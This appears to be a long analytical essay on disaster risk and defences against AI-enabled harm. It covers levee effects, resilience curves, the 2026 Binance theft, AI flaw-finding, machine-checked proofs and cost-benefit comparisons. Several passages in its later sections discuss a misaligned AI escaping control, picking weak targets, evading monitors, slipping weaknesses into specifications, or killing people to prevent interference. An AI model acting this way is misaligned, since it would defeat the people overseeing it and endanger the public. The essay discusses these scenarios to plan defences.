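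*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines this effect in the United States, using thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth sped up more on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding county. This comparison makes it less likely that county-wide growth explains the result, but officials may have chosen to protect land where developers already planned to build.

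Other countries show a similar pattern. Along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, population density rose more on the stretches that had much better protection than others. Sirur reports that researchers also found this effect along the Ganga and Brahmaputra. In Derna, the dams probably encouraged people to settle in the river channel and on its flood plain.

In an invented example, a town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain that floods once every 20 years, so an average of 50 houses flood each year. A levee reduces this to one flood every 100 years. If nobody builds more houses, the average falls to 10 a year. If the town grows to 3,000 houses, the average is 30, which is still an improvement, but each flood reaches three times as many houses as before the levee. If it grows to 5,000, the average returns to 50 and each flood reaches five times as many houses.

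A levee can reduce expected harm while making the worst case worse. This seems to happen in the Mississippi river system. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study which found that levees there increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied. Removing them all would be a mistake, but the people behind them may need more insurance and better evacuation plans than they think.

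The levee effect isn't inevitable. Ding, Lin and colleagues found that it later reversed in the United States, and suggest that regulation of building on flood plains caused the reversal.

Successful AI safeguards could create their own levee effect. If developers' safeguards kept AI-assisted cyberattacks rare for several years, a hospital might reasonably connect more of its machines to the internet and stop practising with paper records. The first attack to get past the safeguards would then do much more damage. This is only an analogy, and it does not justify leaving models unsafe. But it suggests that hospitals should continue their drills even when attacks are rare, perhaps as a regulatory requirement.

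### Measuring recovery

When protection fails, the harm depends on how fast people can restore what they lost. In 2003, the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, now known as the resilience curve. It plots how much of its normal service a system provides at each moment after a shock. The loss is the area between normal and actual service:

Loss = ∫ (100% − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

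*Q*(*t*) is the percentage of normal service at time *t*, and the integral runs from the shock until full recovery.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a power grid to 40% of its normal supply, and engineers restore the rest at a steady pace over 10 days. Plotted over time, the lost supply forms a triangle, so the loss is ½ × 60% × 10 days, equivalent to 3 full days without power. The loss would be 1.5 days if the company had divided its network so that supply fell only to 70%, or if the engineers had needed only 5 days. Doing both would reduce it to 0.75 days.

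The formula's main weakness is that it treats very different losses as equal. A 10% cut in power for 30 days and a total outage for 3 days both count as 3 full days of lost power. A hospital could get through the 10% cut by turning off some equipment. If it had generator fuel for only 2 days of the total outage, patients could die on the third.

The speed of recovery varied widely after Hurricanes Irma and Maria in September 2017. The hurricanes damaged about 95% of the buildings on the island that Sint Maarten shares with Saint Martin. Kelder and colleagues report that most districts of Sint Maarten had power again in less than a week, because the power company had put cables underground after a hurricane in 1995. In Puerto Rico, some towns waited up to six months for power, and surgeons operated by the light of mobile phones. Kelder and colleagues blame the delay on decades of mismanagement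 of the public power company.

A place without any power for six months loses about 26 times as much service as one without it for a week, even if the initial damage was the same. But Puerto Rico is also more than 200 times the size of Sint Maarten and has mountains, so the comparison overstates the benefit of burying cables. Recovery was also uneven within Sint Maarten, where about 20–25% of low-income residents live in informal housing without adequate electricity or water. People in these settlements got no support to repair or rebuild their homes.

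### When nobody outside can help

Both islands could bring in engineers and equipment from places the hurricanes had missed. An AI-assisted cyberattack on many countries at once might leave no such places. If two-thirds of the repair crews in the power-grid example came from elsewhere, the local crews alone would need 30 days instead of 10, and the loss would rise from 3 full days to 9. It could rise much further if the spare parts came from factories that had also lost power.

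Countries that could still help may choose not to. In early 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. Kelder and colleagues describe a study that combined two real crises in the Horn of Africa, the locust swarms of 2019–2021 and the poor harvests and export bans of 2007–2008. In this imagined scenario, many countries in the region lost a third of their food imports and didn't have enough food stored to replace them.

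A second disaster can also strike before people have recovered from the first. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* reports 16 major floods across much of Europe in about two years, including four of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Flood plans rarely consider several extreme floods within a few months, but plans for AI-assisted attacks should consider several attacks in close succession, because an attacker can choose to strike while repair crews are busy.

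### Recovery from collapse

Some researchers have asked whether humanity could recover even if civilisation collapsed everywhere. In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill between half and 99.99% of all people, and judged that none was likely to lead directly to extinction. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could live at first on stored food and supplies. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also expects that survivors would eventually rebuild an industrial society. He worries, though, that we have already burned much of the easily reached coal, which would make a second industrial revolution harder.

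Past recoveries offer only limited support for this optimism. Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and in many places the population took more than a century to recover. Most of the survivors knew how to grow food, and they didn't depend on a power grid. People today have far more knowledge to help them rebuild, but a much smaller share of them could feed themselves in the meantime.

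These arguments also assume that the hazard eventually ends. Floods drain away, and the survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war can start to rebuild once it is over. An AI that had escaped human control might remain and prevent survivors from rebuilding. In that case their coping capacity could be close to zero, and being able to make repairs faster would not help. On the resilience curve, service would never return to normal, and the loss would grow for as long as anyone survived.

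The possibility of permanent loss changes which preparations are most valuable. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90% chance of ending in recovery, with a loss equivalent to 20 years of normal life, and a 10% chance of a permanent loss equivalent to 1,000 years. The expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 118 years. Recovering twice as fast would reduce it to 109. Raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95% would reduce it to 69, a reduction more than five times as large. The 1,000-year figure is arbitrary, and a larger one would widen the gap.

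Seed stores, printed manuals and factories that can run without AI might raise the chance of recovery after a pandemic or a war. If an AI takeover would make the loss permanent, recovery depends mainly on whether people can still shut the AI down.

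## Vulnerability to a hazard that chooses its targets

Burglars who meet a strong lock may well try next door, and terrorists and ransomware gangs choose their targets in much the same way. A misaligned AI system might too. An earthquake, by contrast, does not move to the next town because the houses in one town have been strengthened. When a hazard can shift to weaker targets, a measure that greatly reduces average vulnerability may prevent much less harm than one would expect from the change in the average.

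### The weakest target

Suppose that a region has ten hospitals, and that an attack on any of them succeeds half the time. The government then improves security at nine of them, where attacks now succeed 10% of the time. If targets are random, an attack's chance of success falls from 50% to (9 × 10% + 50%) / 10, or 14%. But an attacker who identifies and attacks the tenth hospital still succeeds 50% of the time, as before.

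The risk equation gives the wrong answer here if an analyst changes vulnerability but holds the hazard fixed. If each hospital received a tenth of the attacks, 14% of attacks would succeed. Instead, 50% succeed because they all go to the hospital where they are most likely to succeed. Competition between AI companies can raise both hazard and vulnerability. An attacker links the two more directly, by assessing how vulnerable the targets are before choosing one.

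Attackers rarely know everything about their targets, which lowers their success rate. An attacker who can't tell the hospitals apart succeeds 14% of the time, the same as a random hazard. One who identifies the weak hospital half the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 14%, or 32% of the time.

Spreading protection evenly can also deter attackers. Suppose a successful attack earns a gang £1 million, and each attempt costs it £300,000, counting the risk of prison. Attacking the tenth hospital gains the gang £200,000 on average, while attacking any of the others loses it £200,000. If the government had spread the same total improvement evenly, attacks would succeed 14% of the time everywhere, and the gang would expect to lose £160,000 wherever it went. Spreading the protection makes no difference to a random hazard, but it might persuade this gang to give up. Equal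 protection isn't always right, though, because a small clinic that could pay only a tenth of the ransom would be a poor target even without better security.

A gang with an automated program might attack all ten hospitals. Protecting nine would then prevent most of the harm, because the gang would break into 1.4 hospitals on average instead of 5. But the chance that it breaks into at least one would still be 1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.5, or about 81%. That chance matters more if one break-in is enough to cause a catastrophe, as it might be if the targets were laboratories that store dangerous viruses.

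### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism researchers argued about this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked possible targets with methods based on the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence". Threat was the probability of an attack, vulnerability was the probability that it would succeed, and consequence was the damage if it did. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that such methods could lead governments to spend money in the wrong places.

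One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two hospitals are equally likely to be attacked and would lose the same amount in a successful attack. At hospital A, attacks succeed 80% of the time when the security staff are away, which is half of all nights, and never when they are there, so its average vulnerability is 40%. At hospital B, attacks succeed 50% of the time on every night, so the formula ranks B as the greater risk. But if the attackers know A's rota and come only when the staff are away, 80% of attacks on A will succeed, and A should rank first.

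Cox also objects to adding up separate scores, since protecting one target changes the risk to the others. The threat number is unstable because it depends on what attackers know about the defences. A government that spends by the ranking gives attackers a reason to strike a lower-ranked target.

Supporters of the formula complained that toy examples are poor evidence about large, real assessments. A toy example can show that the formula can fail, but not how often. There is some evidence that attackers do switch targets. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking.

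According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox and colleagues instead recommend models in which the "defender predicts attacker's best response" to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. In the hospital example, such a model would favour spreading the protection evenly. In 2007 Los Angeles airport began using a model of this kind to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols, so that observers could not learn the schedule.

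These models need an estimate of what attackers want and what they can do. A hospital manager may be tempted to leave this out, because managers know much more about their hospital than about its potential attackers. The CARVER method, which security planners use to rank targets, has no term for threat, so it exaggerates the danger of attacks that nobody can carry out. People who want AI risk assessment to start from society's weaknesses could make the same mistake if they did not also ask what current AI models can do and who would use them.

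### The Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it.

The best evidence on how the theft happened is Binance's own account, which Greig (2026) summarises in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they offered another engineer a fake job, and during the second interview they told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software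 missed. From that computer the hackers took over two more, and by 29 October they had reached the tools that control customers' funds. One successful attempt was enough, although Binance says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts during 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether the attackers' AI or Binance's own AI mattered in the theft. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said afterwards that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the theft, although Zhao was talking about hacking in general. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such attacks much worse soon. The security executive Ori Segal, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the only new element was an AI tool belonging to Binance,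 and that the other steps needed no AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees for "vibe coding", or letting AI write their programs.

Binance's account fits Segal's view best. It lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' methods, and according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), this helped them reach the computers of the engineers who worked on the funds. North Korean hackers were using fake job interviews years earlier, but Binance could not easily have told whether AI had helped to write this fake job offer, so its account can't rule out Zhao's view. Landymore's explanation seems too strong, since the June download could have posed as any popular program.

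The two explanations call for different measures. If the hackers relied on a commercial AI model, its developer might have stopped them by refusing their requests or closing their accounts. If Binance's own tool was the problem, the remedy was to limit what that tool could access.

Better coping capacity would probably have helped in either case. The first transfers, of almost $400 million, alerted Binance, but the hackers took more than nine-tenths of the money after that. Binance says it lost time during the attack because it had to invent procedures for revoking access. It worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion, while the hackers moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. By 31 October, Binance had replaced 98% of the affected token assets, according to EconoTimes, so its reserves protected most customers even though its defences had failed.

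### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before criminals do. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. A message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) records the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
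| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the number of flaws without one tripled. There had been little time to produce fixes for some recently reported flaws, so the final share should be higher than 12%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates from the November total of reports, which makes the two dates slightly harder to compare.

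People are now the main bottleneck. By November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and found that about 94% were real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the same independent check, so some may be mistakes. A fix also protects users only once they install it.

None of these figures measure how fast attackers work. In the PHP case, the first attempted attacks came four days before the fixes. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find the same flaws independently, and some of them may be criminals. Epoch AI tracks the flaws that 21 large organisations disclose, but a flaw that a criminal keeps secret won't appear in its data either. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is finding flaws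 much faster than people fix them, but not whether defenders are staying ahead of attackers.

An unfixed flaw need not lead to disaster. When Anthropic had Claude write attacks on the Firefox browser, the attacks worked only in a test version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. One missing protection was the sandbox, which confines an intruder to a small part of the computer. Attackers sometimes escape sandboxes, but an attack that does so needs at least two flaws instead of one.

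### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Defenders would not have to win this race if they could prove that a program had no flaws of a certain kind. Such proofs used to require so much expert work that few projects attempted them. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

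The project began with existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Unlike a test, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them. Claude wrote each proof in a formal language, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. Rocq would reject any proof with a mistake in its reasoning, so nobody has to trust Claude that the proofs are correct. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way.

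The proofs guarantee that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 MB. This holds for programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs concern compiled code, which differs between kinds of chip, and most servers don't use RISC-V. They also don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use.

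Software that doesn't crash can still be insecure. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list let an attacker bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and gain an administrator's powers, which can happen without a crash. The Binance hackers used stolen credentials, which software would have accepted even if it had no memory errors.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to say which properties have been proved and what the proof assumes, rather than calling whole programs "formally verified". Here the assumptions include the models of the chip and of Linux. Even seL4, which experts had studied for years, turned out to have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is stating what the program ought to do. Their company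 sells help with this, but the argument seems right.

Within those limits, a correct proof rules out memory errors that even better fuzz tests could miss, so no attacker can find them, however capable. Attackers may still find other flaws that today's tools miss, and they can target libraries that have no proofs.

### Favouring defensive technology

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed making defence the general aim of technology policy. He called the approach "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He argued that societies should keep developing technology quickly but give priority to inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. These include stronger infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software, and tools that help people recognise false information.

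Buterin prefers defences that anyone can use, because then no central authority has to decide who is trustworthy. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it keep an unusually decentralised government. An air filter or a secure phone would similarly protect its owner without giving anyone else more power.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he proposed legal liability for harm from AI, as well as defence. If liability proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, to give people longer to prepare.

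Many defensive tools also help attackers, which is a problem for d/acc. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of programs that find software flaws. For biology, it cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

Defenders gain more than attackers from shared knowledge only if they can act on it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between open-source code and land mines. Publishing code helps defenders because its flaws are hard to hide and other programmers can repair them. An army that published a map of its minefields would mostly help the enemy. Publishing flaws in widely used software also becomes more useful to attackers if people find the flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

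Defenders also have to use the tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which discusses organisations that are slow to adopt new security measures, points out that an attacker who invests will beat a defender who doesn't, whatever the technology. A free program that finds security flaws does little for a hospital with nobody to run it, and attackers may be looking for such hospitals.

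### How the balance changes as capabilities grow

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. AI might improve both, so it isn't enough to know which side has the advantage now. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For invasions and cyberattacks, they expected extra investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small invading force can find a gap in a long border guarded by a few troops, but when both sides have enough troops, the defenders can cover the whole border.

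A hypothetical program with 20 flaws shows how this might work for software. Suppose that the attacker and defender search independently, that each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
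|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

As tools for finding flaws improve, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises until each side finds half of them, and then falls. But if the defender fixes only an eighth of the flaws it finds, roughly the share in Anthropic's November figures, the number never falls. With both sides finding 99% of the flaws, the attacker would have about 17 to choose from. Fixing flaws faster may therefore matter more than finding more of them.

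Anthropic expects powerful language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, though attackers may gain in the short term. Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pattern, but nothing guarantees that any period of attacker advantage will be short or that society will avoid a catastrophe during it.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military cases, with missiles probably favouring attackers. It adds that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A finished program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders can in principle remove them all, but nobody can patch the human body in the same way.

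*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls AI's overall effect on the offense-defense balance unclear and contentious. People also use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the cost of attacking, the amount of damage and the incentive to start a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing between defensive projects, but a government deciding whether to restrict a new model still needs to know whether defenders could cope without the restriction.

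### When the attacker is an AI system

Limited knowledge and deterrence reduced the risk in the hospital example, but they may not do so for a misaligned AI system. If a hospital uses the system to run its network, the system already has information about where the weak points are. Prison would not deter it, and the risk of being shut down might, but only if people could still detect an attack and act in time. If neither limit applied, the system's chance of success would be closer to 50% than to 14%.

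Which defences would still work depends largely on whether they use AI themselves.

| Defence | Does it run on AI? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls for power and water | No | Too few staff who know how to use them |
| Offline records | No | An attack that also stops people from restoring service |
| Human approval for large payments or the use of weapons | No | Deceiving or persuading the people who approve |
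| Machine-checked proofs | AI can write them, but a simpler program checks them | A badly chosen specification |
| AI that finds and fixes software flaws | Yes | Leaving some flaws in place, or adding new ones |
| AI that watches for suspicious behaviour | Yes | Sharing the other system's goals or blind spots |

Binance responded to the theft partly by expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. That may work well against North Korean hackers, but less well if the AI monitor is watching a copy of itself. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they are copies that miss the same attacks, 10% do. Using models from different developers should help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Researchers have also found that some models can evade their monitors.

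Defences that don't use AI are easier to trust, but most of them only limit the damage. A power company with manual switches can keep supplying electricity after cutting off a misbehaving AI system, but it can't stop that system from running on computers elsewhere.

Proofs are the most interesting exception because people can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI. Even a misaligned system can't get a false proof past a sound checker. It could still write a specification that leaves out the weakness it plans to use, and Keles counts such definitions among the hardest parts of a proof to check. So people would need to write the specification themselves, or at least understand it well enough to notice what was missing.

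## Which measures reduce expected harm most

Governments and foundations can't pay for every defence against AI catastrophe, so they need to know how much expected harm each one would prevent for its cost. That amount depends little on whether the hazard or the vulnerability is considered the real cause of a disaster.

### Cost per percentage point

Suppose a country expects cyberattacks on its hospitals to do £100 million of harm a year. If that harm is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, cutting any one of them by 10% saves £10 million, regardless of which explains most of the past damage. Suppose also that better safeguards on AI models would make attacks 10% rarer for £8 million a year, and that offline records would make each attack 10% less damaging for £2 million. Both measures save more than they cost, but the records cost £0.2 million for each 1% reduction in harm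 and the safeguards cost £0.8 million, so the country should start with the records.

Reducing the number of attacks and reducing the damage from each attack are partial substitutes, because each prevents less harm when the other has already been done. If expected harm is £100 million, halving either one would save £50 million. Halving both would save £75 million, so the second measure adds only £25 million. A hospital therefore gains less from its offline records if AI developers' safeguards work well. The overlap is small for small improvements, and two 10% cuts together reduce harm by 19% instead of 20%.

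This makes it hard to judge a measure on its own. A programme that halves the damage per attack for £30 million a year would be a good investment only if nobody improves the safeguards. The hospitals usually have to decide before they know whether anyone will. If both outcomes are equally likely, the programme saves £37.5 million a year on average, which is more than it costs.

### Prevention, response and resilience

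Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use the same kind of product to think about extinction. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience (in a narrower sense than elsewhere here) lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then:

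*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that prevention fails and the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking how many times one could halve each probability, because halving any of them halves *p*. Counting percentage points can mislead, since lowering *g* from 20% to 10% halves the risk of extinction, but lowering it from 95% to 85% reduces the risk by only about a tenth. When a large asteroid hits the earth, *g* is close to 100% and people can do little to lower it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

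For most risks, the paper recommends spending on all three layers, because each layer gets more expensive to improve. Suppose halving the chance that a layer fails costs £1 billion the first time and £4 billion the second. A government with £3 billion can do this once for each layer and cut the risk to an eighth. If it spent everything on one layer, it would only halve the risk, because the remaining £2 billion wouldn't cover a second halving. But a government with only £1 billion has to choose one layer, so defence in depth is mainly advice for large budgets. It would also be bad advice if one layer stayed cheap to improve, since the government could keep halving the risk there.

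The advice fits an engineered pandemic better than an AI takeover. A pandemic grows through many rounds of infection, each of which gives people a chance to respond, and it may never reach isolated communities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. In their classification, it could reach global scale in very few steps. It would also try to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans. If *g* and *e* are both close to 100% for such an AI, their halving rule favours spending most of the money on prevention.

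Their analysis doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks, or how the layers affect one another. For example, they point out that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment but also make it harder for terrorists to move. The formula counts only extinction, but halving *c* also halves the deaths from smaller catastrophes, whereas halving *e* helps only once a catastrophe has become global. Someone who cares about all deaths should therefore give prevention somewhat more weight than the formula does.

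### A pandemic and a takeover compared

The figures in this example are invented. Over some period, there is a 1% chance that someone uses an AI model to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which gives 100,000 expected deaths. There is a 0.5% chance of an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion people, which gives 40 million.

Halving the deaths from the pandemic would save 50,000 expected lives. Work on AI models would save as many if it cut the probability of a takeover from 0.5% to 0.499375%, a relative reduction of 0.125%. This comparison alone is not enough reason to abandon work on pandemics.

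However, some measures against pandemics could also make a takeover harder. An AI might use a pathogen against people, as in *AI 2027*, and masks and clean air would hinder such an attack. If these measures made a takeover 2% less likely, they would save another 800,000 expected lives. That would bring the total to 850,000, with 94% of it coming from the lower risk of takeover.

That 2% figure also has the least evidence behind it. MIRI would presumably put it near zero, and Buterin would put it higher. So people who disagree about the value of air filters may agree about pandemics and disagree only about takeovers.

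Different assumptions can reverse the ranking:

| Change to the figures | Expected lives saved by halving pandemic deaths | Cut in takeover probability that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 0.125% |
| A takeover has a 0.01% chance | 50,000 | 6.25% |
| The pandemic would kill 1 billion people | 5 million | 12.5% |
| Both changes | 5 million | None is large enough |

In the last row, eliminating the risk of a takeover would save only 800,000 expected lives, so pandemic work is the better choice whatever work on AI models costs, provided the pandemic measures fit the budget. In the other rows, the better choice depends on what the money can buy. Suppose £1 billion would halve pandemic deaths, and the same sum spent on alignment would make a takeover 0.05% less likely. Even with the original figures, the alignment work would save 20,000 expected lives and the pandemic work 50,000.

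It can be uncertain whether a measure reduces or increases harm, as well as by how much. Nielsen, for example, fears that alignment research speeds up the race to superintelligence. Suppose a research project has a 60% chance of making a takeover 1% less likely and a 40% chance of making it 1% more likely. On average it cuts the probability by 0.2%, which reduces expected harm more than halving pandemic deaths would. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the average cut is 0.1%, and halving pandemic deaths would reduce expected harm more.

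Forecasters also disagree about the pandemic figures. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

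The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the three main tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecast fell to 0.2%, but it rose to 1.3% when the forecasters imagined a trial in which half the novices succeeded. The real trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

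The example also treats extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves. Someone who gives weight to future generations will consider a takeover much worse, which lowers the break-even figures. How much weight to give them is a moral judgement that forecasts can't settle.

### Comparing the measures

Two imagined catastrophes are not enough to rank actual measures. The costs and speeds below are rough judgements because few comparable estimates exist.

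| Measure | Cost | Evidence that it works | Speed | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Low to moderate, paid by developers | Tests and forecasts; weak for open models | Weeks to months | Misuse of the protected model, and some of its own bad behaviour |
| DNA synthesis screening | Low | Mostly forecasts and tests of screening software | One to two years where the law requires it | Pathogens made from synthetic DNA |
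| Protective equipment | Moderate | Strong for filtering, weaker for whole epidemics | Months to build a stockpile | Most airborne diseases |
| Clean indoor air | High | Similar to protective equipment | Years | Most airborne diseases |
| Software hardening | High and continuing | Strong for particular flaws, unclear overall | Days for a repair, years for old systems | Cyberattacks by people or AI |
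| Backup systems | Moderate | Good for ordinary failures | Weeks for records, years for power | Cyberattacks, storms, accidents and AI failures |
| Emergency plans for AI incidents | Low | Very little | Months | Many incidents, while people can still act |

The resilience chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, keep working through it, recover, or adapt afterwards. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. The chapter finds little concrete evidence about how well most of these measures work against harm from AI, though research on natural disasters and other fields gives some reason to expect that they help.

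Benefit-cost studies of natural disasters are more precise. In 2019 the US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved $6 for every dollar spent, including about $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. Analysts can calculate such ratios because they know roughly how often rivers flood. For AI, the ratio depends almost entirely on a guess about probability. A £1 billion programme that would prevent £100 billion of damage in a pandemic returns £6 for every pound if the pandemic has a 6% chance of happening, but only 50p if the chance is 0.5%.

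When a measure helps against several hazards, its expected value depends less on any one probability estimate. Suppose a backup generator has a 1% chance of being useful in an AI-assisted attack, a 5% chance in a storm and a 10% chance in an ordinary power failure. If it does about equal good in each, cutting the first estimate to zero lowers its expected value by only a sixteenth. This is a good reason to begin with measures that also help against familiar hazards, though they won't necessarily be effective against the worst ones.

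### Model safeguards and DNA screening

To make a virus from scratch, someone usually has to order pieces of its DNA from a company. The company can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. By the definitions used here, screening reduces the hazard because it keeps materials from attackers, but it also counts as societal adaptation because it does not change AI models.

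The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the most useful estimate of what safeguards and screening could achieve together. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With both safeguards and screening in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

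The 0.4% figure is for a scenario with both measures in place, so it can't show which one should get the next million pounds. The scenario's safeguards also require the most advanced models to stay closed, so that nobody can download and alter them. Current practice is far from this, particularly for the specialised AI tools that biologists use. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, and that eight of 13 tools classed as high-risk were open source.

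DNA screening can still stop someone who has used an unprotected AI tool, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it. However, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a possible future AI coach that helps people get around this screening. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the current checks against lists as uneven and recommends a standard system that uses AI.

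The United States replaced its rules for screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA, and take full effect in October 2027.

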